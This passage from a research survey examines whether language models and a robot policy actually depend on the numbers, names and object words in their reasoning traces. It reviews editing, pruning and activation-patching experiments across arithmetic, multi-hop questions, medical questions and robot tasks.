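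To test whether the model used the stored values, Zhu and colleagues changed one number in a finished trace to a random number of the same length, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They measured success by the flip-to-target rate. In one example, they changed a carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which is the correct result given the new carry. The table gives the results for 9,999 multiplications of two four-digit numbers.

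| Outcome of the edit | Problems |
|---|---|
| The answer was the one that the edited value implied | 7,383 |
| The model took a shortcut that skipped the edited value | 1,291 |
| The model made a mistake when adding the partial products | 767 |
| A partial product did not match the digits written for it | 496 |
| Other errors | 62 |

The success rate was 74%, and higher on the grid problems. Some of the multiplication edits were easy to follow because they changed the final result stated in the trace, which the model only had to copy. In the 767 addition mistakes, however, the model may have used the edited value and then got the sum wrong.

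The analogy to a program fails when the model takes shortcuts, which it usually did when multiplying by 0 or 1. In one problem, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 as the model worked out 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed correctly, but the model still gave 7967000 for the whole line, apparently by copying 7967 and adding zeros. A program that collected its result from the stored digits would have given a different number. The trace had the same format as in every other line, so a reader couldn't tell that the model hadn't used the digits in this one.

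The analogy also leaves out a limit on how much a model can calculate between one written value and the next. A program can do any number of operations before it stores a result. When Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring cells of a five-by-five grid, the model had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding for each value it wrote. It still produced one- and two-digit values correctly, but its accuracy on larger values fell almost to zero.

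These experiments used one small model that was trained to follow a fixed procedure on tens of thousands of problems and couldn't solve the larger ones without it. In Kang and colleagues' tests on three-digit addition, GPT-OSS-20B usually corrected a single changed number instead of using it, so a written number does not always work like a variable.

### Deleting the least useful tokens

Long multiplication has no names or pronouns with which to compare the numbers. Word problems do, and Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, ranked every token in such traces by how well the trace held up without it. They call their method greedy pruning. It starts with a question, a complete trace and the correct answer, and works as follows:

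1. Delete one token from the trace, and have a model calculate how probable the remaining trace and the answer are, given the question.
2. Put the token back, and do the same for every other token.
3. Permanently delete the token whose absence leaves that probability highest.
4. Repeat with the shortened trace until it reaches the desired length.

Tokens that go early matter least by this measure. In each round the method tries to keep the following quantity as high as possible:

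log P(reasoning kept, answer | question)

The method is "greedy" because it makes the best single deletion at each step and never undoes one, so it may miss a better combination. It recalculates every score after each deletion, which matters when tokens depend on one another. For example, if a trace contains 24 twice, either copy may be dispensable until the other is deleted. Scores from the complete trace predicted later deletions worse than updated scores did. But recalculating takes a lot of computation. Removing 30% of the tokens from about 8,000 traces took 20 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

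Singh and Hakkani-Tür applied the method to traces for 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had GPT-5 mini sort the tokens into six categories. The table covers traces that Qwen2.5-7B both wrote and pruned, and compares how long the tokens in each category lasted with how long they would have lasted under random deletion.

| Category | Examples | How long the tokens lasted |
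|---|---|---|
| Symbolic mathematics | digits, operators, currency signs | Much longer than random deletion |
| Grammar | articles, prepositions, punctuation | About the same |
| Narration | "first", "we need to" | About the same |
| Entity names | "Natalia", "book", "pages" | About the same, or slightly shorter |
| Mathematics in words | "half", "twice", "total" | Shorter |
| Pronouns and similar references | "she", "it", "this" | Much shorter |

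The pattern was similar for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. To check that the surviving tokens were useful, Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained weaker models on the shortened traces. These models solved more problems than models trained on traces shortened to the same length by other methods, including one that used GPT-4 to judge which tokens were important.

The ranking depends partly on the choice of objective, which is the sum of two terms:

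log P(reasoning kept | question) + log P(answer | question, reasoning kept)

The first term rewards a trace for being predictable, whether or not it helps with the answer. Deleting a surprising token therefore removes a much larger penalty than deleting a predictable one. Digits in an equation are often predictable, since a capable model assigns high probability to the correct number after "24 − 2 =". When Singh and Hakkani-Tür tried deleting the most predictable tokens first, symbolic mathematics was deleted early. Greedy pruning may therefore keep symbols partly because they add little to the penalty.

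They also ran a version that uses only the second term, which comes closer to measuring whether the answer depends on a token. Symbols were still deleted later than average and pronouns were still deleted early, but both moved closer to random deletion. Narration, entity names and mathematics in words became hard to distinguish from random deletion. The first term therefore doesn't fully explain why symbols stand out, but the full ranking of six categories doesn't show how much the answer depends on each one.

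The ranking also depends on the pruning model. Qwen2.5-7B solves 91% of GSM8K problems. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür pruned the same traces with Llama 2 7B, which solves 25%, symbols and pronouns stayed at the two ends of the ranking, but entity names went from lasting slightly less than average to lasting longer than average. Perhaps a weaker model needs the names to match each number to the right person, though the experiment did not test this.

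Singh and Hakkani-Tür state that the ranks are "not intended as faithful or causal explanations of a model's internal computation". The fact that pronouns are removed early also doesn't show that changing one would be harmless. A model can usually fill in a missing "she", but changing it to "he" in a problem about a brother and a sister could lead the model to assign the sister's eggs to her brother.

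### Why verbs can seem to matter more than numbers

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same word problems. In their activation patching experiments, they first had the model solve a problem with a trace and saved its internal values at every token. Then they gave it the same problem with an instruction not to show any steps, and inserted the saved values from one token at the end of the prompt. They counted how often the model then answered correctly.

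| Source of the inserted values | Correct answers, Llama (%) | Correct answers, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| Entities | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Unclassified words such as "the" and "for" | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Results of calculations | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Numbers going into calculations | 13.2 | 11.5 |

Without patching, and when showing no steps, Llama solved 8.7% of the problems and Qwen solved 19.8%. Compared with these scores, patching in values from verbs helped a great deal, while values from numbers helped Llama slightly and lowered Qwen's score.

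The models' output after the patch suggests an explanation. Values from verbs and entities often led the model to write out its reasoning despite the instruction, and it then had a good chance of solving the problem. Values from mathematical tokens tended to produce a short reply that went straight to an answer, usually a wrong one. So values from a verb may have caused the model to resume reasoning in sentences, even though they contained no part of the solution. The good results for words such as "the" fit this explanation. Position also mattered, since tokens from the first quarter of a trace did better than those from the last quarter in both models.

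The experiment tests whether the values at one token are enough to get a model to the answer, not whether the answer depends on that token. In the egg problem, a verb from the first sentence might be enough to start the model reasoning, and the model would then write 24 and rely on it. The two results do not conflict, but only the typed edit tests whether the answer depends on the number.

Mehrafarin and colleagues also report that for more than 99% of problems, at least one patch produced the correct answer, even when the original trace had ended in a wrong one. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because they tried each token at each of half the layers, which is a very large number of attempts per problem. About a fifth of the successful patches still worked with random values of the same size.

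### Arithmetic errors, changed units and false claims

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, compared a wrong number with other kinds of damage. They gave 13 models the opening steps of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it, then did the same with a damaged version. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of damage:

- **Arithmetic error:** one equation gives the wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15.
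- **Unit conversion:** a result appears in different units, such as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes.
- **Flattery:** after a correct equation, the text says that the problem's author thinks the result is something else.
- **Skipped steps:** the solution breaks off early with "Therefore, the answer is:".
- **Extra steps:** the solution contains irrelevant remarks, for instance about someone's favourite number.

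The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when solutions were damaged, both on average and for the smallest model and one of the largest. The last column gives the rise in robustness for each tenfold increase in model size, based on a line fitted across all the models. Robustness is accuracy on damaged solutions divided by accuracy on undamaged ones.

| Damage | Average loss, 13 models | Loss, Ministral 3B | Loss, GPT-5.2 | Rise in robustness per tenfold size |
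|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 18.0 | 58 | 7 | 0.194 |
| Unit conversion | 8.6 | 33 | 8 | 0.065 |
| Flattery | 2.8 | 7 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Skipped steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Extra steps | 0.4 | 6 | 0 | 0.006 |

Wrong numbers reduced accuracy the most, and their effect varied the most with model size. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 95% to 39%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. The replies suggest that the difference depends on whether a model corrects the wrong number or carries it forward. When a solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27. When another gave 40 − 7 as 89, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and used 33. Given the same faulty solution, Mistral Large wrote that it would review the steps for mistakes, then used the right figure without identifying the error.

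The size estimates are rough because several companies do not publish their models' sizes. Aravindan and Kejriwal assumed 500 billion parameters for the smaller closed models and up to 2 trillion for the largest. Each test had 100 problems, so GPT-5.2's seven-point loss is a net difference of seven problems.

The kinds of damage are harder to compare than they appear in the table. The flattery edit leaves the correct equation in place, so the model can use it. Some of the false claims are absurd, such as three quarters of 4,000 being −8,528. The extra remarks go into an otherwise intact solution, which in one example already includes the answer. The unit edit changes both a number and a unit but keeps the quantity the same. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution with these results because many questions do not specify the units for the answer. In some cases, a model that used seconds as its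 unit may have been right.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish answers that follow the damaged text from answers that are wrong for another reason. In one flattery example, a person does 30 squats and adds 5 each day, and the text says that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B treated the daily increase as itself growing by 5 and answered 60, which is neither the correct 45 nor the 4 in the text.

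The solutions came from the dataset, so the models were continuing reasoning they had not written. Jia and Mu had Gemma 2 9B continue from its own traces with some numbers altered. The altered numbers led to a wrong answer about 6–9% of the time on GSM8K, where the model mostly bypassed them without comment, but about 65–68% of the time on harder arithmetic.

### Copied and computed numbers

An informal experiment on GPT-4 in 2023 had already shown that models could recover from altered numbers. It changed a random number in a correct GSM8K reasoning trace by up to 3, deleted the rest, and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the right answer in 68% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. Even on problems it could not solve without a trace, GPT-4 reached the right answer 65% of the time.

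Because changing one number at a time can miss a dependence on repeated copies, the same experiment also used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The credit due to number *i* out of *n* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other numbers, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the log-probability that the model gives to a later number when only the numbers in S are visible. In other words, φᵢ is the average difference that revealing number *i* makes, taken over every order in which the numbers could be revealed. If 24 appears three times and the model goes with whatever value most of the copies give, each copy gets a third of the credit.

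On one sample passage, the credit was spread more evenly for GPT-4 than for earlier models. This could mean stronger models check a number against several sources. But a single passage is weak evidence, and replacing the numbers with underscores produces text unlike a model's usual input.

A more important objection applies to all the experiments that alter numbers at random. Some numbers in a trace are copied from the question, and others are calculated. In "4 × 6 = 24", the model can easily look up the 4 and the 6 in the question again, but it would have to redo the multiplication to recover the 24. If changing a copied number doesn't affect the answer, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the trace, so an average over all the numbers makes the trace look less important than it is. The experiments would be more informative if they reported calculated numbers separately,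 or weighted each number by how much work the model would need to replace it.

Zhu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by editing results and carries rather than the numbers being multiplied. The pruning study's category of symbolic mathematics, however, includes both copied and computed numbers, so we can't tell from it which kind explains why symbols survived pruning for so long.

### Changing the worked examples instead

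Two studies from 2022 altered the solutions to the worked examples in the prompt, and the model then wrote its own chain of thought for a new question. These studies are sometimes cited as evidence that the numbers in a chain of thought don't matter, but they didn't alter the chain of thought the model wrote.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. One of their examples asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. The invalid version of the solution subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35 and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, ran similar tests on PaLM 62B, a Google model. The table gives the main results on GSM8K.

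| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Answers only, no reasoning | 15.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | Correct reasoning | 48.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | Invalid reasoning | 39.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | Numbers that do not match the example's question | 27.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | Wording that does not match the example's question | 32.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Neither numbers nor wording match | 11.0 |
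| PaLM 62B | Answers only, no reasoning | 10.1 |
| PaLM 62B | Correct reasoning | 27.4 |
| PaLM 62B | Greek letters instead of numbers | 25.7 |
| PaLM 62B | Wrong equations | 24.4 |
| PaLM 62B | Equations removed | 21.5 |
| PaLM 62B | Equations only | 10.0 |
| PaLM 62B | People and objects that do not match the example's question | 16.6 |

Replacing the numbers in example solutions lowered text-davinci-002's score by 21 points in Wang and colleagues' study, but swapping numbers for Greek letters lowered PaLM's by less than 2 in Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's. The results probably differ because Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put the same letters in the example's question, so question and solution still matched, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the numbers only in the solution. Changing people and objects only in the solution also lowered PaLM's score sharply. In both studies, then, the models did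 much worse when an example's solution had little to do with its question. Wang and colleagues found that after such examples, text-davinci-002 used fewer of the numbers in the new question. When neither numbers nor wording matched, most of the traces they read were about something else.

Invalid examples, however, did not make the model reason invalidly. When it reached the right answer after seeing them, its reasoning was nearly always sound. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model could already do the arithmetic and that the examples mainly showed it what a solution should look like. Later models relied even less on the examples. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid examples and found that ChatGPT still solved 79.2% of the problems and GPT-4 89.5%, nearly the same as with valid examples.

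None of this shows whether a model relies on the numbers in its own trace. Suppose a prompt contains solved problems full of wrong sums, and the model then answers the egg question by writing "4 × 6 = 24" and "24 − 2 = 22". The wrong sums in the prompt clearly did not matter, but the answer may still depend entirely on the 24. The only way to find out is to change the 24 after the model has written it.

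Training a model on bad traces does more damage than showing it a few in a prompt. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that the accuracy of models trained with swapped traces for grade-school problems fell sharply relative to models trained on correct traces as the problems required more operations. The working-memory account would predict this, because a model that has learned to write the wrong intermediate results has nothing useful to read back, which matters most when there are many steps.

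## Names and linking facts in multi-step questions

In the egg problem, changing "Mara" to "Devi" leaves the answer at 22. A name matters more when the next step has to look something up under that name. Here is a made-up set of facts:

> Orla's sister is Brin. Brin's teacher is Tam. Dov's teacher is Wex.

A model that is asked who teaches Orla's sister might write "Orla's sister is Brin, and Brin's teacher is Tam" and answer Tam. Researchers usually call Brin a bridge entity. The question never mentions Brin, but the model needs the name to link the first fact to the second. Suppose an experimenter changes the first "Brin" to "Dov" and deletes everything after it. If the model relies on the written name, it will answer with Dov's teacher, Wex. The edit implies a definite answer only because the facts include Dov's teacher. Without that fact, the model could not follow the edit, so a return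 to Brin would tell us little about whether the model relies on the written name.

Some multi-step questions don't require a model to work out a linking name. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), which examines how reasoning models fail on multi-step questions, gives examples of several types. To answer "Why did the founder of Versus die?", a model must work out that the founder was Gianni Versace. But "Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins?" already contains both names, so a model could easily recover from a changed name in its reasoning by rereading the question.

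A model can also find a linking entity without writing it down. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) examined models trained to answer questions such as who instructed the teacher of someone's advisor. Just before the answer, the models' internal values encoded the person reached at each of up to four steps, with later steps in deeper layers, and the answers relied on this information. The models needed a great deal of training data to do this, but they show that a name in a trace may repeat information the model already has.

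### Invented names

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used patching experiments to test whether the written name determines the answer. They used 250 problems, 50 for each chain length from two to six steps, with facts of the form "The r of X is Y", where X and Y were invented words. The model had to write the name it reached at each step and then the answer. The prompt included irrelevant facts and the facts needed to get from each substituted name to a different final answer.

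The analysis includes only the 224 Qwen3-4B runs and 120 Qwen3-1.7B runs in which the model followed the format and answered correctly. The table shows how often each intervention switched the answer to the predicted one.

| Intervention | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the name where the model states it | 76.9 | 54.8 |
| Edit the same name in the text | 88.2 | 67.6 |
| Patch a random position | 11.3 | – |
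| Patch the original fact in the prompt | 83 | – |

For the larger model, patching the stated name worked almost as well as patching the fact it came from. In another control, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane inserted a name from an unrelated problem. The model gave that name as its answer in only 1–15% of cases, so it was not just repeating whatever name they inserted.

The 76.9% comes from patches at layer 8 of 36. Patches at layer 4 did slightly better, at 78.3%, but the effect disappeared by layer 20. Apparently the model reads the name from the early and middle layers as it writes the next words, so changes to deeper layers no longer matter. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did not use layer 4 for their main result because the internal values there still mostly encode which word is present, so a patch that early is close to swapping the word itself.

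In a case-by-case comparison of the two methods, 111 answers switched only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch. The paper concludes that text editing overstates the effect of the stated steps on the answer. The model can see an edited name, so it may reread the now-inconsistent trace and answer from that.

But if a model rereads its trace and answers from it, the answer depends on what the trace says, so the trace is load-bearing. Patching also replaces the name less completely than a text edit does. After a patch at layer 8, the original name can still affect later words through the layers below. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch covers only part of the name. Text edits even had a higher success rate than patches to the original fact in the prompt, which were supposed to set the upper limit. So at least some of the 11-point gap probably comes from the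 limits of patching.

For Qwen3-4B, the gap fell from 20.2 points on two-step problems, the easiest, to 6.6 on six-step problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane warn that text edits are therefore most misleading where the reasoning looks most fluent and people are most likely to trust it. The patching rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length, so the gap narrowed because text edits succeeded less often on longer chains. One likely reason for this drop is that edits to the last step, where the model only has to copy the new name into its answer, make up half the edits in two-step problems but only a sixth in six-step problems. An early edit in a six-step problem also leaves several lookups that could go wrong. It is unclear why easy copying did not help patching in the same way.

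About a quarter of the edits changed the name at the end of the chain, which is the answer itself rather than a link to another fact, so the overall figures don't measure only the effect of changing links.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the patching rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this as a sign that the weaker model's stated reasoning becomes narration as problems get harder. However, the model may have used the new name and then made a mistake in a later lookup. The text-edit rate was only 9 to 19 points higher than the patching rate across this range, so it must have fallen steeply too. That fits the lookup explanation, since a text edit puts the new name directly in the text the model reads.

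Counting only correct runs may also have made the smaller model look better than it is. In Pan and Pan's arithmetic tests, differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of the gap that this filter created for GLM-5.3. If the filter works similarly in tests with names, it matters more for Qwen3-1.7B, where it removed over half the runs, than for Qwen3-4B, where it removed a tenth.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge that two small models from one family can suggest a trend with model size but cannot establish it. Their task also involves only looking up invented words, and they caution that results may differ for mathematics, programming and ordinary questions.

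### Names in real questions

When a question uses real names, a model may remember the right answer regardless of what is in its reasoning trace. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) tested this on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They took finished traces from four Qwen3 models, replaced the correct answer with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, then ended the reasoning and had the model answer immediately.

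Between 39.9% and 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model. In 27.5–41.8% of the edited cases, the model answered with the inserted title, even though the paragraphs supporting the correct answer were still in the prompt. The title may have been an implausible answer, such as a film when the question asked for a city, so a better-matched replacement might have had a larger effect. The edit replaced the final answer rather than the linking entity, so the model did not have to look anything up under the new name.

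Their main experiment used more plausible replacements. They changed a fact in the supporting paragraphs, such as Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, and had the model write a trace from the changed version. Then they restored the original paragraphs and asked for the answer. They also did the reverse, giving the model the changed paragraphs with a trace written from the originals. These traces were consistent throughout, unlike a trace with one edited word.

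The model either continued directly from the trace as its own reasoning or received the trace and then the paragraphs in a new request. The table shows how often the answer followed the paragraphs instead of the trace.

| Model | Questions | Continuing its own reasoning (%) | New request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MuSiQue | 11.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | HotpotQA | 13.6 | 74.2 |
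| Gemma4-E4B | MuSiQue | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | HotpotQA | 14.1 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue | 10.7 | 40.7 |

When the models continued their own reasoning, they repeated the trace's outdated answer in 65.6–87.0% of cases. In two of the three models, most of the difference between continuing the reasoning and answering a new request came from the order of the material, since the new request put the paragraphs last. A model that ignores a name in a new request may therefore still rely on the same name in its own reasoning.

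The last line of the trace mattered most. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, keeping only that line left accuracy within 2 points of accuracy with the full trace, while removing it lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. The last line usually contains the conclusion, so changing a linking entity but leaving the conclusion in place may have no effect, even if the model needed the link to reach it.

Earlier models appear less responsive, though the measurements are not directly comparable. In *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) found that logical edits to HotpotQA traces changed 25.1% of correct answers when the model had ordinary fine-tuning and 84.6% when it had been trained on such edits. They counted any change of answer, including changes the edit did not imply.

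### Following a checklist or a query

In many practical systems, a model fills in a checklist or writes a database query before deciding, so that a person can correct its work. Somov and colleagues tested 12 models on four tasks of this kind. They edited true-or-false entries, query terms and variable values rather than names, but the fact-checking task raises the same question about memory.

The table gives averages over the 12 models. The last column counts only cases where the decision matched the intermediate work both before and after the edit.

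| Task | Intermediate work | Matched before edit (%) | Matched after edit (%) | Matched both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True-or-false marking list | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| Checking claims about a table | Query on the table | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| Predicting a program's output | Values at each step | 46 | 30 | 23 |

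Comparing the rates before and after the edit is more informative than comparing the first and last columns, because the last column adds a second condition and so can never exceed the first. Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between those two columns as evidence that models appear consistent until someone edits their work. After the edit, the rate fell slightly in grading, fell more in fact-checking and program tracing, and rose for claims about tables. Even so, the models followed the edited work only about half the time or less on most tasks.

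Whether a model follows its intermediate work seems to depend partly on whether it can answer without it. The models judged 82% of the factual claims correctly without a checklist, but got only 27% of the chemistry grades right without a marking list. Somov and colleagues suggest that, in fact-checking, models tend not to revise a verdict they have already reached. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its edited fact-checking list only 12% of the time, compared with 74% for Llama 3.1 70B, so size alone does not explain the result.

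Telling the models to treat the edited work as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" did not reliably help. On fact-checking, the share of cases that matched both times fell from 31% to 21% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 26% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer responses that followed the edits raised its grading score from 52% to 73%. It also raised fact-checking accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the model followed the edited checklist no more often than before. When the models passed the checklist to an external tool, the gap on fact-checking shrank to 3 points or less.

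### Medical and legal questions

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, damaged the reasoning traces of 14 models on medical exam questions by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, inserting irrelevant remarks and changing a token. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original score. Among nine open models tested both with and without a trace, writing one slightly lowered accuracy at the median, so there was little benefit for the damage to remove.

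This is weak evidence about medical names. Xu and colleagues describe one edit as replacing a "decisive token", but it changes a randomly chosen number by a few units and never replaces one drug or disease with another. Many of the numbers, such as a patient's age, may also appear in the question. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong.

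They also edited the questions, in one case changing "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute condition and chose the same drug. Across the 11 models whose traces they could read, 72.9% of the clinically meaningful edits had no effect on either the trace or the answer. An unchanged answer was usually acceptable, since two clinicians found no clear change in the correct answer for 98.5% of a sample of edited questions. It is more telling that the traces often omitted the new information. This helps show whether a trace reflects the question, but not whether the answer depends on the names in the trace.

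In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a plausible but flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning. They counted a response as faithful if the argument changed the model's reasoning or answer and the model either stayed consistent or explained why it had changed its position. The model also had to be consistent without the argument. Averaged over 12 models, the faithfulness rate was 70% for legal questions, 52% for questions about medical research abstracts and 28% for mathematics.

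These scores do not show that legal names matter more than numbers, because each inserted argument contained many kinds of content. The scoring also counts a model as unfaithful if it sensibly rejects the flawed argument in the open and returns to its original answer, because the argument did not change its conclusion. To find out whether names matter in legal reasoning, an experimenter would have to change one party, court or precedent and work out how the decision should change.

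### Does memory hide reliance on the trace?

A model can't remember facts about invented names, so comparing invented and familiar names could show whether memory makes a trace look less important than it is. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for documents, but not for traces. They replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 encyclopedia passages on well-known subjects with invented ones, keeping relationships such as the order of events. They then asked nine models the same 12 questions about the real and invented versions of each passage.

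On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, every model scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions. Only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers were the real-world ones, though many should have been if the models were recalling facts instead of reading. So familiarity helps, but seldom by directly supplying a remembered answer.

Accuracy was lowest when about half the details were invented, and partly recovered when all of them were. Tighidet and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the altered passage and the model's prior knowledge of the real names that remain. Changing one name in a trace about real people creates a similar mixture, so a model may handle the edit less well than it would if every name were invented.

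Repeatedly using a familiar word in a new way can weaken the influence of its usual meaning. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced the name of a treatment with "toaster" throughout a body of medical evidence. A probe trained to tell real treatments from non-medical words initially classified the model's internal representation of "toaster" as non-medical, but consistently classified it as a treatment after about six mentions. This was a case study of one word, and the model may not have used the new meaning in its answer. Still, the result suggests that changing one mention of a familiar name could have much less effect than changing every mention.

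Li and colleagues' results also suggest that memory was not the main reason their models followed or ignored a trace. In half of their conflicts, the current paragraphs contained the invented answer, so following them could mean contradicting what the model knew. In those cases, moving the trace to a new request still made gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B follow the paragraphs 45.1 to 59.0 points more often, close to the overall increase of 50.0 to 60.6 points.

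Edits to invented names in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's study succeeded much more often than the inserted titles in Li and colleagues' study, as one would expect if memory hides the model's reliance on the trace. But the studies used different models, and only the first let the model keep reasoning after the edit. A direct test would use the same chain of facts with familiar names and with invented ones, and change the same linking entity in both traces. Both prompts would have to state all the facts, so that the model could reread them equally easily. A higher flip-to-target rate with invented names would then be good evidence that memory hides reliance on the trace.

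## Object names and directions in robot plans

Some robots run on a vision-language-action policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A few of these policies first write a reasoning trace of a few sentences, which may name the objects on a table, give their positions and state the next movement. An experimenter can therefore edit each kind of content in the same traces and see how the robot's behavior changes. Two research groups have done this with the same policy, DeepThinkVLA, and got conflicting results for object names.

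### From trace to movement

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, describe how the policy works. It has 2.9 billion parameters and controls a robot arm in short cycles:

1. It reads the instruction and the latest camera images.
2. It writes a trace, one token at a time.
3. It reads the images, the instruction and the trace together and produces the next ten movements in a single pass. Each movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

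After the ten movements, the model starts again with new images and writes a new trace. When the instruction is to turn on the stove, a typical trace gives the stove's position, includes a statement that the arm is near it, and ends with "Turn the knob on the stove."

With V for the images, L for the instruction, R for the trace and A for the movements, the process is

P(A, R | V, L) = P(R | V, L) × P(A | V, L, R)

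The last term shows that the movements also depend on the images and the instruction, so the policy may be able to use either one to recover the original content after an edit.

Yin and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate demonstrations, using traces that other models had written. They then trained it in simulation, with a reward for completing tasks and a small reward for following the trace format. Neither reward depended on the trace's content, so this second stage did not directly penalise movements that contradicted the text.

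On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the policy succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 93.8% for a version Yin and colleagues trained the same way without traces. When they changed the limits on the robot's joints in a separate test, success fell by 24.4 points, or by 27.7 points when they also hid the trace from the policy. The trace therefore seems to help a little, but these comparisons don't show which words in it matter.

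### Seven edits to the same traces

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, edited DeepThinkVLA's reasoning traces after the policy generated them but before it produced any movements, leaving the images and the instruction unchanged. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, they tried seven edits on LIBERO's 40 tasks, with 2,400 episodes per condition. The table gives the main results.

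| Edit to the trace | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Swap every object name for another | −8.3 |
| Reverse the directions | Within 4 |
| Shuffle the sentences | Within 4 |
| Replace half the tokens with random ones | Within 4 |
| Have a language model write a plausible but wrong plan | −0.5 |

The remaining edits added irrelevant text and replaced gradually larger shares of the tokens.

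The name swap uses a list of 29 object names. A program replaces each listed name in a trace with another name drawn at random, using the same replacement for every mention in that trace. In the stove example, the altered trace might include an instruction to turn the knob on the cream cheese.

Random tokens had surprisingly little effect, given that they must have destroyed many names too. But they would also have left some correct names in place, and they did not consistently name a different object. A consistent wrong name may do more damage than a missing one. Kang and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic, where GPT-OSS-20B followed an edited number far more often when every copy was changed.

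The language model's rewrite disrupted the robot less than the mechanical swap because a plausible plan has to name the objects on the table. Llama 3.1 70B could get the steps wrong and still keep most of the names that help the policy choose its target. The mechanical swap replaced those names even when the result was absurd. How wrong a plan looks to a reader is therefore a poor guide to how much it will disrupt the robot.

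The loss averaged 8.3 points but varied widely across LIBERO's four groups of ten tasks. The third version of the study, from October 2026, attributes this variation to what the robot needs language for in each group.

| Task group | What the robot needs language for | Loss from swapping names (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To know which of ten goals to pursue in the same scene | 19.3 |
| Spatial | To know which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 |
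| Long | Little, because the scene mostly determines the task | 4.7 |
| Object | To know which object to put in the basket | 3.2 |

The explanation fits the Goal tasks well, since the image is compatible with all ten goals. The Object tasks are harder to explain, because they depend on an object's name but show the smallest loss. One possible reason is that each Object scene has only one task, so the policy may have learned to recognise the task from the scene. Writing a trace helped most on the Long tasks in Yin and colleagues' comparison, by 6.0 points, but swapping names lowered performance on them by less than 5 points. Part of the trace's benefit on these tasks may come from something other than names.

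Trinh and colleagues describe these results as observed rather than tested. They collected the results before writing an analysis plan and report no significance tests, so the ranking of the edits only describes what happened in one policy.

### When the trace and the instruction disagree

The third version adds an experiment that Trinh and colleagues planned in advance. They used only the Goal tasks and swapped object names in the instruction, the trace or both. Each row of the table covers 600 episodes, and success always means completing the original task.

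| Instruction | Trace | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3 |
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction, then names swapped | 76.5 |
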